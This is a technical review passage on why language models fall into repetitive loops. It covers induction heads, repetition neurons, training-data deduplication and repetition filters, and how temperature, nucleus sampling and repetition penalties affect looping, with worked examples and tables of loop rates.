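The researchers then replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that only went back and forth between the start and the root. This did not noticeably change the model's behaviour early in a walk, but once a walk had looped for a while, the probability of jumping back rose towards one. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6.16 to 33.52 in the version where the training walks never tried a wrong path.

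The model had learned to predict more looping after several loops, because a walk that has looped that often is probably one of the rare walks that loop forever. The puzzle with five equally likely paths required a larger share of looping examples, 1%, to produce the effect. With that share, the average probability of the most-visited path rose from about 21% on the first visit to the root to about 80% on the tenth.

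The researchers changed only the training examples, so the result is direct evidence that those examples caused the difference in the models' behavior. They suggest that large models learn the same behavior from the few documents in their training data that repeat text many times. For a model trained on such documents, a sentence that has just appeared ten times is statistically likely to appear again. Whether this explains most of the self-reinforcement in real models remains untested, since the experiment used small models and an artificial puzzle.

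### Parts of the model that copy

Each layer of a model divides attention among many separate units called heads. Some of these, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, which makes that token more likely to come next. If "Wait, I'm wrong" appeared earlier, an induction head makes "wrong" more likely when "Wait, I'm" appears again. The same process could explain the false matches in long decimal expansions.

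Induction heads are hard to remove because they help a model pick up patterns from examples in its prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found this in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*. They took 100 repetitive texts that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had written with greedy decoding, and had the model write each one again with some of its heads switched off at the point where the repetition had begun.

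Switching off the 3% of heads that behaved most like induction heads sharply reduced repetition. Switching off more heads brought some of it back, and switching off randomly chosen heads also reduced it somewhat. The researchers conclude that many heads contribute to repetition, so it is hard to control by removing particular ones.

Switching off induction heads also made the model much worse at recognising patterns. In a separate test, the model saw ten labelled examples and then had to decide whether a new sequence of letters followed a pattern, such as XHXH. With the top 3% of induction heads switched off, the share of patterned sequences it labelled correctly fell by 75 to 77 percentage points.

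Other work looks at neurons, the much smaller and more numerous units that process information after each round of attention. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) studied four open models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. The researchers collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each model and looked for neurons that were more active in the 30 tokens after repetition began than in the 30 tokens before. A small number stood out, mostly in the middle and final layers, and the most responsive became more active as the repetition continued.

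Setting these neurons to zero from the start of the repetition reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Increasing their activity in normal texts made repetition more common. In one example, Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sinks when the researchers activated the neurons. It finished its sentence, then began copying sentences it had written before the intervention, which suggests the neurons promote copying from earlier text.

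Hiraoka and Inui estimate that repetition neurons account for about 30% of repetition and list the rest as an open question. Activating random neurons also produced many repetitive texts, though fewer than activating the repetition neurons. A model may therefore start to repeat itself when something disturbs its internal state, even if the disturbance is unrelated to copying.

Doan and colleagues then tested how heads and neurons work together. Switching off 250 repetition neurons in the final layers of Llama-3.1-8B cut repetition by up to 40% but lowered the model's score on the pattern test by 38 to 68 points. Switching off the same number in the middle layers also reduced repetition and lowered the score by only about 2 to 7 points. Switching off both the induction heads and the final-layer neurons damaged pattern recognition more than switching off either group alone. The researchers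 infer that the heads detect a repeated pattern and the neurons then strengthen the copying.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on wasteful output, describes a theory from Wang and colleagues that loops arise when induction heads dominate the scores for the next token, leaving the other heads little influence. This would explain why entropy collapses. The review also cites Mahaut and Franzon, who found two separate mechanisms behind repetition, one of which relies on the machinery of in-context learning. If they are right, removing induction heads could stop only some loops, which is consistent with the partial success of the experiments on heads and neurons.

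Both studies used short texts and counted a text as repetitive if the same ten tokens appeared three times at regular intervals within 100 tokens. Neither included chains of thought that run for thousands of tokens, so the results support the general idea of copying machinery better than they explain a particular statement loop.

All of this internal evidence comes from open models, because outside researchers cannot inspect or switch off parts of Claude, Gemini or GPT-5. Some closed models produce loops that look similar, as Gemini did in 2025. It is reasonable to infer that similar mechanisms cause them, but similar output can have different internal causes.

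### The disagreement over size

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, but Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and either size or distillation. The two groups tested some of the same models, so their results can be compared directly. The table uses the lowest temperature in each study, which was greedy decoding for the contest problems and 0.1 for LoopBench.

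| Model | Contest mathematics, Pipis and colleagues | LoopBench statement loops, Duan and colleagues | LoopBench numerical loops, Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | Not tested | Not tested |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 61.43% | 30.64% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Not tested | 45.14% | 30.43% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 45.43% | 21.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not tested | 10.28% | 25.29% |
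| Qwen3-14B | Not tested | 7.14% | 29.57% |
| Qwen3-32B | Not tested | 7.57% | 33.43% |

In the R1-Distill-Qwen family, the largest model looped less than the 7B model in both studies, and on LoopBench it had fewer statement loops and fewer numerical loops. At this low temperature, as in the main LoopBench results, the largest Qwen3 model had fewer statement loops than the smallest but more numerical loops.

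The link with size disappears when models from different families are compared. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped in 37% of its answers to the contest problems, while QwQ-32B, which is the same size, looped in 4%. Duan and colleagues found a similar gap in statement loops on LoopBench, with respective rates of 45.43% and 7.86% at a temperature of 0.1. Training evidently matters more than size in this comparison.

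The evidence against a link with distillation is weaker. Duan and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model that looped on 15.43% of LoopBench at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 29.29% for Qwen3-8B. This shows that a distilled model can be fairly stable, but Pipis and colleagues claim that students loop more than their own teachers, and Qwen3-8B is not this model's teacher.

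Settings also affect the rates. Duan and colleagues applied a mild repetition penalty to all the open models, while Pipis and colleagues used none. The two groups also counted loops by different rules. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 49% of answers on the 2024 and 2025 contests in one study, but on 5 of the 30 problems from 2025 in the other. The trend within a model family is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

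That trend is hard to extend to frontier models. Claude and Gemini looped less on LoopBench than almost all the open models, but their sizes are not public and their training differs in many ways. Pipis and colleagues conjecture that a model of any size will loop if the problem is hard enough. The few loops from Claude and Gemini are consistent with this, but nearly all of them were numerical, and the star-graph experiments did not test long arithmetic.

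## Filtering repetition out of training data

Developers can first act against loops when they choose the training text, which they filter in two ways. Deduplication removes documents or passages that occur many times across the collection. A repetition filter checks each document separately and discards it if too much of its text repeats.

### Deduplication

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about ten times less often.

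Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies require a measure of similarity. DeepMind describes the one it used for its language model Gopher in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). It takes all the 13-word sequences in two documents and computes

J = (sequences found in both) / (sequences found in either)

If J is above 0.8, DeepMind deletes one of the two documents at random. A small edit to a short page can bring J below that threshold. A page of 100 words has 88 13-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters 13 of them. The two versions then share 75 sequences out of 101, so J is about 0.74 and both pages stay in the collection.

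*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates. Newer pipelines therefore make several passes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes one pass for exact copies, one for near-copies, and one for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (about 500 characters of English).

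Deduplication reduces memorisation more than it reduces loops. A model may memorise a sentence that appears on 60,000 pages, but if each page contains it only once, none of them is an example of text that repeats itself.

### A repetition filter at work

Gopher's repetition filter targets repetitive pages. *Scaling Language Models* justifies the filter on the grounds that such pages tend to be uninformative and that repetitive training data may be part of why models repeat themselves. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) adopts Gopher's rules and also lists preventing repetitive output among its aims.

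The filter makes thirteen measurements and discards a page that exceeds any of the limits. Suppose it receives this invented page from a garden's website:

```
The garden has roses, herbs and a small round pond.
Call us today to book a visit.
Tours start at ten in the morning and end at noon.
Call us today to book a visit.
Children can feed the fish with help from a guide.
Call us today to book a visit.
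Dogs are welcome if you keep them on a lead.
Call us today to book a visit.
```

The page has 69 words, so it passes a separate rule that discards pages with fewer than 50. It has 315 characters, including spaces, and the four copies of the repeated line make up 120 of them. The table treats the page as one paragraph.

| Measurement | Gopher's limit | Invented page |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate lines, as a share of all lines | 30% | 50% |
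| Duplicate paragraphs, as a share of all paragraphs | 30% | 0% |
| Characters in duplicate lines | 20% | 38% |
| Characters in duplicate paragraphs | 20% | 0% |
| Characters in the most frequent 2-word sequence | 20% | 10% |
| Characters in the most frequent 3-word sequence | 18% | 17% |
| Characters in the most frequent 4-word sequence | 16% | 20% |
| Characters in all duplicate 5-word sequences | 15% | 38% |
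| Characters in all duplicate 6-word sequences | 14% | 38% |
| Characters in all duplicate 7-word sequences | 13% | 38% |
| Characters in all duplicate 8-word sequences | 12% | 0% |
| Characters in all duplicate 9-word sequences | 11% | 0% |
| Characters in all duplicate 10-word sequences | 10% | 0% |

When several sequences are equally frequent, the table uses the longest. The page exceeds six limits, so the filter discards it. It would exceed all six even if the first copy of the line did not count as a duplicate. The last three values are zero because the repeated line has only seven words and the text around it differs each time.

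If the owner rewrites three of the four copies as "Phone now and reserve your tour", "Ring the office to arrange a day" and "Get in touch and choose a date", the page still contains the same request four times, but it passes all thirteen tests.

Other developers set different limits. *The German Commons* (2025), which describes a collection of German text, allows duplicate 5-word sequences to fill up to 39% of a document, so the original garden page would barely pass. But it limits the most frequent 4-word sequence to 13%, which is stricter than Gopher's limit, and the page would fail that test. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) includes a variant of Gopher's rules that cuts the limit for duplicate 10-word sequences from 10% to 3%.

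DeepMind tested its filters by training small models on the text that remained after each stage of processing. Filtering and deduplication both made the models better at predicting text from other collections. That is a good reason to use them, but the tests did not measure how either one affects loops.

### "Repetition In, Repetition Out"

The best-known study of that effect came two years after Gopher's filters. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) measured repetition with a score called rep-2, the share of two-word sequences in a text that are repeats:

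rep-2 = 1 − (number of different two-word sequences) / (total number of two-word sequences)

Two copies of "Call us today to book a visit" in a row contain 13 two-word sequences, 7 of them distinct. Their rep-2 is therefore 1 − 7/13, or about 46%.

The researchers sorted the training text in each of five collections by its rep-2 score and divided it into six parts with equal numbers of words. They then trained a separate instance of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. This is only a correlation, because repetitive texts may also differ from others in subject and style.

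In their main experiment, they kept all the text but randomly hid repeated word sequences from the model's attention during training, so that it often had to predict the next word without seeing the repetition. For comparison, they trained other models with the same number of randomly chosen tokens hidden. The table shows the average rep-2 of human text and of the models' output with greedy decoding.

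| Collection | Human text | Ordinary training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated sequences hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 3.56% | 47.05% | 38.33% | 9.78% |
| FreeLaw (legal texts) | 2.77% | 51.74% | 38.82% | 10.15% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 4.53% | 73.96% | 63.43% | 25.24% |

Hiding repeated sequences worked much better than hiding random tokens, so the effect did not come just from hiding some of the text. This is strong evidence that GPT-2's loops depended on what it had learned from repetition in its training text.

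The method also made the models worse at predicting real text. On Wikitext-103, perplexity rose from 21.98 to 28.26. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, and a value of 22 is equivalent to choosing among 22 equally likely words. Some repetition is evidently useful to learn from. Li and colleagues examined 300 examples from Wikitext-103 and found that almost half of the repetitions served a grammatical purpose and about a quarter were tied to the text's subject. An article about generals has to keep using the word "generals", and hiding the earlier uses made the model noticeably worse at predicting the later ones.

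The result is often cited as a case for cleaner data, but it also shows the limits of filtering documents. The articles in Wikitext-103 contain little repetition, yet a model trained on them produced text with about 13 times as much repetition as the articles themselves. Discarding pages full of duplicate lines would hardly have changed the dataset.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on sets of instructions and answers. Its rep-2 fell from 47.79% to 15.08% after training on a set with little repetition, but only to 41.63% when they mixed in examples made from Wikitext-103, which were more repetitive. The two sets differ in other ways, so repetition may not explain the whole gap.

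Later work supports the link but shows that it doesn't account for all looping. Better data may help explain why the instruction-tuned models that Pipis and colleagues tested barely loop. Filtering is harder for reasoning models, because their training text contains some repetition that developers want to keep.

### Useful moves that can become loops

A good chain of thought may restate the problem before trying a new method, abandon an approach that leads to a contradiction, or recheck a sum. These steps become a loop when a model keeps repeating them without producing any new information.

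Some developers add such moves on purpose. The training data for Olmo 3 includes about 840 million tokens of synthetic examples of reasoning skills such as backtracking and self-evaluation. Some of the solutions must include a mistake and then recover from it. The Olmo 3 report cites earlier research in which models that already checked their work and backtracked gained far more from later training on mathematics than models that did not. Filtering out every return to an earlier step would therefore remove useful training examples.

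Counting words cannot separate the useful returns from the useless ones. *SWEET* (2026), which compares pairs of reasoning traces (records of a model's chain of thought), asks a judge to do this. It tells the judge to treat rederiving an established result, or rechecking a confirmed answer without adding a useful check, as unproductive. Independent verification and justified corrections are not treated as unproductive. Applying such a standard to every trace takes much more work than counting repeated sequences, but counting would miss a semantic loop, just as it missed the reworded garden page.

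A stricter word count would catch more loops but also more legitimate text. Many lines of a computer program may contain only a closing bracket, and tables repeat the same labels and units. DeepMind applied its repetition filter only to web pages, which made up 48% of Gopher's training data, and exempted its separate collections of code, books and news.

### How developers filter chains of thought

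Open developers mostly filter reasoning traces using simple counts with generous limits. Olmo 3's filter looks for sentences or paragraphs that appear at least 10 times and phrases that appear at least 50 times. *JT-DA* (2025), a report on a model for analysing tables, allows at most 20 repeats. *MMFineReason* (2026), a paper on a collection of reasoning about images and text, flags any trace in which a sequence of 50 units appears at least three times, then discards or regenerates it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also filters traces by repeated sequences.

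These rules can give different results for the same trace. In the earlier example, a model writes "Wait, let me add the numbers again" eight times while adding up a bill. Olmo 3's rule keeps this trace because eight is fewer than ten. MMFineReason's rule flags it if the units are tokens and overlapping sequences count, because some 50-token sequences occur three times in the 72 repeated tokens. But that rule would also flag a careful solution that quotes a long question three times.

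JT-DA's second filter discards traces if more than half of their tokens are low-information words, including contrastive conjunctions. This could catch some semantic loops, since Duan and colleagues found that words such as "But" become unusually frequent just before the wording starts to repeat. However, most semantic loops would probably stay below the 50% limit.

Filtering removes few traces, typically between 0% and 1% per phase in *Olmo 3*. About 0.1% of the answers from QwQ-32B, one of the models that supplied the traces, contained massive repetition. According to the report, extreme repetition can occur even in traces that reach the correct answer, so checking the answers does not remove it. A separate rule discards traces that never finish, so the repetition filter only has to catch loops that the model eventually escaped.

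Loops may be worth removing even when they make up only 0.1% of the training data, because that share of looping examples was enough to make loops reinforce themselves in small models trained on the star-graph puzzle.

### What filtering achieves

*Ministral 3* (2026), a report from Mistral, gives the clearest example of a filter that was not enough. Mistral removed traces with excessive repetition before training its reasoning models. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, still produced "lots of repetition and infinite generations" after ordinary training on the remaining traces. This repetition fits the finding that student models can loop far more than their teachers. Mistral then trained the model to match a larger model's next-token probabilities rather than just the text, which made it less verbose.

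Filters may work better when they select traces in which the model makes progress. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) inserted hints where a model had stopped making progress, then trained a student model on the resulting traces. Removing 219 traces in which even the strongest hints had led to no progress mainly helped the student finish its answers. Students also tended to repeat themselves more when their training traces contained more hints. Keeping only correct traces did not solve the problem, because a student trained on 768 of them often failed to finish.

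*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examines reasoning traces that keep branching into new approaches. It shows one such trace from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a similar one from a student model trained on its output. Another student, Qwen2.5-7B, performed better when retrained without the traces that branched most often. Its faults seem to have come partly from traces that a search for repeated wording might well have missed.

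Another option is to remove only individual steps from a trace. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tested a filter that drops steps too similar to earlier ones, including some that are reworded. The filter performed worse on benchmarks than a simpler method that trains on segments of the traces. Benchmark scores do not show which method would reduce loops more.

For agents, the equivalent is to remove records that contain repeated actions. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), AI systems had to build training sets for other models. On software repair tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen-3.8-Max removed records with too many repeated commands. On a test of tool use, Kimi K3 removed records with repeated tool calls.

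Closed developers' methods are harder to assess. DeepMind published the exact limits of its filter for Gopher, a closed model, but not the training data or the filtering software. Those limits date from 2021, before reasoning models, so they are not evidence of how Google now filters the chains of thought it uses to train Gemini.

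## Choosing tokens differently: temperature and repetition penalties

Developers and users can change how the software picks each token from the model's scores without retraining the model, and doing so takes little compute. Some controls make the choice more or less random, and others lower the scores of tokens the model has already used.

### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

Temperature divides every score by the same number, so it never changes the ranking of the tokens, only how far apart their probabilities are. For two tokens a and b with scores zₐ and z_b, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is

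pₐ / p_b = exp((zₐ − z_b) / T)

Halving the temperature squares the ratio of two tokens' probabilities. If one token is four times as likely as another at T = 1, it is sixteen times as likely at T = 0.5 and twice as likely at T = 2.

A high temperature also raises the probability of thousands of unsuitable tokens. Software therefore often combines it with a cut-off. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least P. In both cases the software discards the other tokens and rescales the probabilities of the set S that remains:

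p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ for each token i in S, where the sum runs over S

If three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, top-k sampling with k = 2 drops the last one and rescales the other two to about 74% and 26%. Nucleus sampling with P = 0.9 does the same, because the first two add up to 91%. If the first token had a probability of 95%, nucleus sampling would keep only that token, while top-k sampling would still keep two.

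### Why randomness helps less inside a loop

Randomness is most useful before a loop begins. In the earlier example of a hard step in a proof, the model assigned 30% probability to restating old material and about 23% to each of three candidate steps. Greedy decoding always restates the old material. Sampling at T = 1 picks one of the candidate steps 70% of the time, and even at T = 0.1 it picks one about 20% of the time.

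Once the model is repeating itself, each copy makes the next more likely, and the same settings have much less effect. Suppose that at every step the model has only two options, a token that continues the loop and one that leaves it. If the looping token has probability p at T = 1, the chance of leaving on a given step at temperature T is

q = (1 − p)^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

and the chance of leaving at some point in the next 20 tokens is 1 − (1 − q)²⁰.

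| Probability of the looping token at T = 1 | Chance of leaving within 20 tokens, T = 0.67 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 18% | 60% |
| 0.9999 | 0.002% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 0.999999 | 0.000002% | 0.002% | 0.2% |

When the probability of continuing the loop is 0.99, a moderate change in temperature makes a large difference to how soon the model leaves it, but when the probability is 0.999999, none of these temperatures gives the model a realistic chance of leaving soon. A much higher temperature would, but it would also turn ordinary text into nonsense.

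Nucleus sampling keeps high-temperature text readable by cutting off unlikely tokens, but this can also make an established loop impossible to leave. With P = 0.95, a looping token with probability 0.99 is the only one kept, so the model always picks it and the 18% chance of leaving the loop shown in the table falls to zero.

### What raising the temperature achieves

Pipis and colleagues tested models on contest mathematics with no repetition penalty and each model's default top-k and top-p settings. Loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the two OpenThinker3 students still wrote substantially longer answers at those temperatures than QwQ-32B, their teacher. More generally, models with less capacity wrote longer answers even after the loops had gone.

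Results on the problem about sorting twelve letters into pairs suggest why. When the smaller student continued its answer from just before the final loop, GPT-5 found a useful insight in 1 of 50 continuations at a temperature of 0.7 and in 8 at 1.0. It found one in 32 of the teacher's continuations at 1.0. More randomness helped the student find useful steps, but it still found them far less often than the teacher.

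The star-graph puzzle allows an exact comparison between a trained model and a perfect learner. The model has to find the one path from a central root to a goal. In one version with hard-to-learn paths, the training walks took the right path from the root 50% of the time, took a wrong one 20% of the time and jumped back to the start 30% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the trained model's walks averaged 67.4 steps, while a perfect learner's would average 24.6. Within the same length limit, the model reached the goal about 72% of the time, while a perfect learner would reach it almost every time.

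The result was different when the model only had to choose evenly among five paths. Its errors there were small, and at a temperature of 1 its walks were about as long as those in the training distribution (29.56 steps compared with 29.92). Pipis and colleagues conclude that temperature is a reasonable fix for small learning errors and a stopgap for large ones. In the puzzle with hard-to-learn paths, very high temperatures also made the model sometimes jump between unconnected points.

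LoopBench, Duan and colleagues' set of long calculations and puzzles, shows that the benefit also depends on the kind of loop. The table gives loop rates for some of the open reasoning models at the lowest and highest temperatures tested.

| Model | Statement loops, T = 0.1 | Statement loops, T = 1.0 | Numerical loops, T = 0.1 | Numerical loops, T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.43% | 3.86% | 30.64% | 14.86% |
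| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.43% | 2.15% | 21.43% | 11.43% |
| QwQ-32B | 7.86% | 2.12% | 38.14% | 18.00% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.57% | 0.86% | 33.43% | 18.00% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 17.57% | 3.65% | 44.57% | 21.43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 33.43% | 9.00% | 19.71% | 38.86% |

As temperature rose, statement loops became rarer in all twelve reasoning models. Numerical loops also became rarer in most of them, but their rates still ranged from about 3% to 39% at T = 1.0. In the two Phi-4 models, numerical loops roughly doubled, contrary to the paper's general statement that more randomness reduces repetition. The trend was not always steady either, since gpt-oss-20B had fewer numerical loops at T = 0.6 (13.71%) than at T = 1.0.

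Duan and colleagues interpret the numerical loops at T = 1.0 as a sign of a strong built-in tendency that survives high randomness. But the settings were less random than that temperature suggests, because the researchers also used nucleus sampling with P = 0.9, which always selects a token whose probability is at least 90%. They also raised top-k from 5 to 15 to 30 along with the temperature, so the results do not isolate the effect of temperature. Still, numerical loops persisted under a combination of settings that people might plausibly use.

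The two papers also differ on how a higher temperature affects accuracy. Duan and colleagues say that it reduces loops but often lowers accuracy, though they cite earlier work for this and report no accuracy figures of their own. Pipis and colleagues write that the accuracy of many reasoning models can improve substantially as the temperature rises. They can both be right, because a higher temperature can help a model that would otherwise loop and never reach an answer, while a model that does not loop has less to gain from randomness and can still lose precision.

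### Penalties and bans

Penalties change the scores themselves, before temperature and the cut-offs apply. The multiplicative repetition penalty comes from Keskar and colleagues' *CTRL* (2019), a paper on a language model of that name. It divides the score of every token that has already appeared by a number θ greater than 1:

z′ᵢ = zᵢ / θ

Dividing a negative score would bring it closer to zero and make the token more likely, so common implementations multiply negative scores by θ instead.

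This penalty's strength depends on the size of the scores. Scores of 10 and 4 give the same two probabilities as scores of 30 and 24, because only the difference between the scores matters. But if the first token has already appeared and the second has not, a penalty of 1.1 lowers the 10 by about 0.9 and the 30 by about 2.7. The same setting can therefore be mild in one model and strong in another.

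Presence and frequency penalties subtract from the score instead. If token i has appeared cᵢ times, then

z′ᵢ = zᵢ − β − α cᵢ when cᵢ is at least 1, and z′ᵢ = zᵢ when cᵢ is 0

The presence penalty β applies once, however often the token has appeared. The frequency penalty α grows with every use.

A ban on repeating any sequence of n tokens is stricter than any of these. Before each choice, the software finds every earlier place where the last n − 1 tokens occur. It sets the score of each token that came next in those places to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

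All of these controls can damage repetition that a task needs. Suppose a model is writing a safety report on 20 fire doors, all of which close properly:

```
Door 1 closes properly: yes
Door 2 closes properly: yes
Door 3 closes properly: yes
```

The table assumes that "yes" and "no" are the only options at the end of each line, and that the model gives "yes" a score of 10 and "no" a score of 4. It shows the probability of "yes" if all the earlier lines were correct.

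| Line | No penalty | Repetition penalty, θ = 1.1 | Presence penalty, β = 1 | Frequency penalty, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Door 7 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Door 13 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 50.0% |
| Door 20 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 2.9% |

The frequency penalty would make the model list safe doors as faulty, even though it scores the right answer much higher. A ban on repeated four-token sequences would cause this error sooner. If each word and the colon is one token, "closes properly: yes" is a four-token sequence that already appears in the first line, so the model has to write "no" for the second door and can write neither answer for the third.

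The repetition and presence penalties do little harm here because they do not grow as the loop continues. They also do little to stop the loop, because the probability of the looping token does grow. If that token has a probability of 0.9999 and one alternative has the rest, their scores differ by 9.2. A presence penalty of 1 reduces the gap to 8.2, which raises the chance of leaving the loop from 0.01% to about 0.03% per token. A frequency penalty of 0.5, which grows with each use, closes the gap after 19 uses, provided the model has not used the alternative.

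In a long chain of thought, a presence penalty often can't favor an alternative over the looping token, because most common words have already appeared and the penalty lowers all their scores equally. A frequency penalty lowers a token's score more the more often it has appeared, but it also builds up on ordinary words and punctuation. After 400 commas, even a frequency penalty of 0.1 lowers the next comma's score by 40, which effectively rules it out.

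Numerical loops are an extreme case. If each digit is one token, all ten digits usually appear early in a long decimal expansion, and a presence penalty then has no effect on the choice between them. A repetition penalty divides all ten scores by θ. If the scores are positive, this has the same effect on that choice as multiplying the temperature by θ. The penalty of 1.1 that Duan and colleagues applied to every open model would therefore act on digits like a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, which may partly explain why so many numerical loops remained. The researchers chose the penalty to match standard practice and did not run the models without it, so the LoopBench results cannot show how many loops the penalty prevented.

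Pipis and colleagues point out that repetition penalties have a similar goal to the training walks that favoured untried paths, which stopped greedy loops in the star-graph puzzle. In that puzzle, a single token selects the path, so avoiding the token means avoiding the path. But a method of proof takes hundreds of tokens, most of which it shares with other methods. Penalising those tokens can push a model towards different words but not a different idea, which could turn a verbatim loop into a semantic one.

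Penalties also make the end token relatively more likely, because it cannot have appeared earlier in the same answer. This can stop a loop, but it can also end a good answer too early.

### Decoding that may never stop

Cut-offs can prevent an answer from ending even when the model would always end it without them. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*. They call a model consistent if the probability that it writes forever is zero, and a decoding method incomplete if it considers only some of the vocabulary at each step. Incomplete methods include greedy decoding, top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable.

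Suppose, for example, that a model gives the end token a probability of 0.1% at every step. If the software samples from the whole vocabulary, the chance that the answer is still going after N tokens is 0.999ᴺ. This chance is less than one in a trillion at 30,000 tokens and tends to zero as N grows, so the model is consistent.

Suppose that two other tokens are always more probable than the end token. Top-k sampling with k = 2 then removes the end token every time, so the answer never ends. Nucleus sampling with P = 0.95 has the same effect if the tokens more probable than the end token always add up to at least 95%. Both methods prevent the answer from ending without any change to the model. Adjusting the temperature doesn't help with top-k, because temperature doesn't change how the tokens are ranked.

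Welleck and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first keeps the end token among the candidates at every step, whatever its rank. The second builds the model so that the probability of the end token rises towards one as the text grows. Both guarantee that the text ends, but the model may not have solved the problem by then.

The theorem shows that under some decoding methods, a model can generate text endlessly even if it always has some chance of stopping. It does not estimate how often this happens, and in practice a length limit stops the output. The theorem concerns recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind current language models, but the simple case above applies to any model that writes token by token.

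### What developers recommend

Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature of all Gemini 3 models at the default of 1.0, warning that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* also advises against changing the default top-p and top-k values.

The developers of some open models give similar warnings but recommend lower temperatures. Pipis and colleagues cite the Hugging Face pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, where the developers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, about 0.6 for both models. The lowest safe temperature evidently depends on the model. The two-option example also suggests that a temperature of 0.6 works mainly by preventing loops, since it gives a model little chance of leaving an established one.

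The Qwen3 model card (2025) warns against greedy decoding because it can cause endless repetition, and it also suggests a presence penalty between 0 and 2 if repetition occurs. It adds that higher values may make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. The language mixing is understandable, since a word in another language is often a token the model has not yet used.

Developers of closed models have increasingly stopped letting users change these settings. OpenAI did this early, fixing temperature and top-p at 1 and the presence and frequency penalties at 0 when it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024.

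Anthropic restricted the settings in stages. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, users cannot set both temperature and top-p in the same request to Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. Anthropic kept this rule for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models accept neither setting. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7 and, in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, for Claude 5 Sonnet.

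OpenRouter's users can still send these settings, but they have no effect. Elsewhere, sending them can make a request fail. In the Cursor forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, the Cursor team explains that its code editor was still sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 through Amazon's Bedrock service, although the model no longer accepted one.

Google has also restricted sampling settings. In *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio*, a post on Google's developer forum, Manuel_Cojulun asked why he could no longer adjust temperature in the company's web interface. He was told that this was intended, though he could still change it through the API. Tech Dev Notes (2026), an archive of changes to Google's documentation, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as deprecated in its entry for July 21, 2026. According to Google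 Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model ignores custom values for all three and returns an error if a request includes a presence or frequency penalty.

The software developer Vincent Schmalbach writes in a blog post that the temperature setting no longer works in Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but that the models still answer requests that include it. Developers of older programs therefore can't detect the change by checking whether requests succeed. He also reports that future Gemini generations will reject such requests. Google suggests that users who want more predictable answers give the model written instructions, but an instruction does not reproduce the effect of a sampling setting.

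If users cannot change the sampling settings, they cannot cause loops by setting the temperature too low. Loops can still occur at the developer's own settings, as they did with Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on LoopBench. Users also cannot respond to a loop by raising the temperature or adding a penalty, and outside researchers cannot repeat the temperature experiments on these models.

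## Training models not to loop

Sampling settings change a model's scores after the model computes them, so they leave its tendency to loop intact, but further training can reduce it. After pre-training, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good example answers. This makes those answers more probable but teaches the model little about avoiding loops, because none of the examples shows a loop labeled as a mistake.

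Developers have tried to train models not to loop by penalising repeated words, comparing whole answers, correcting the single token at which a loop began, or changing the rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Unlikelihood training

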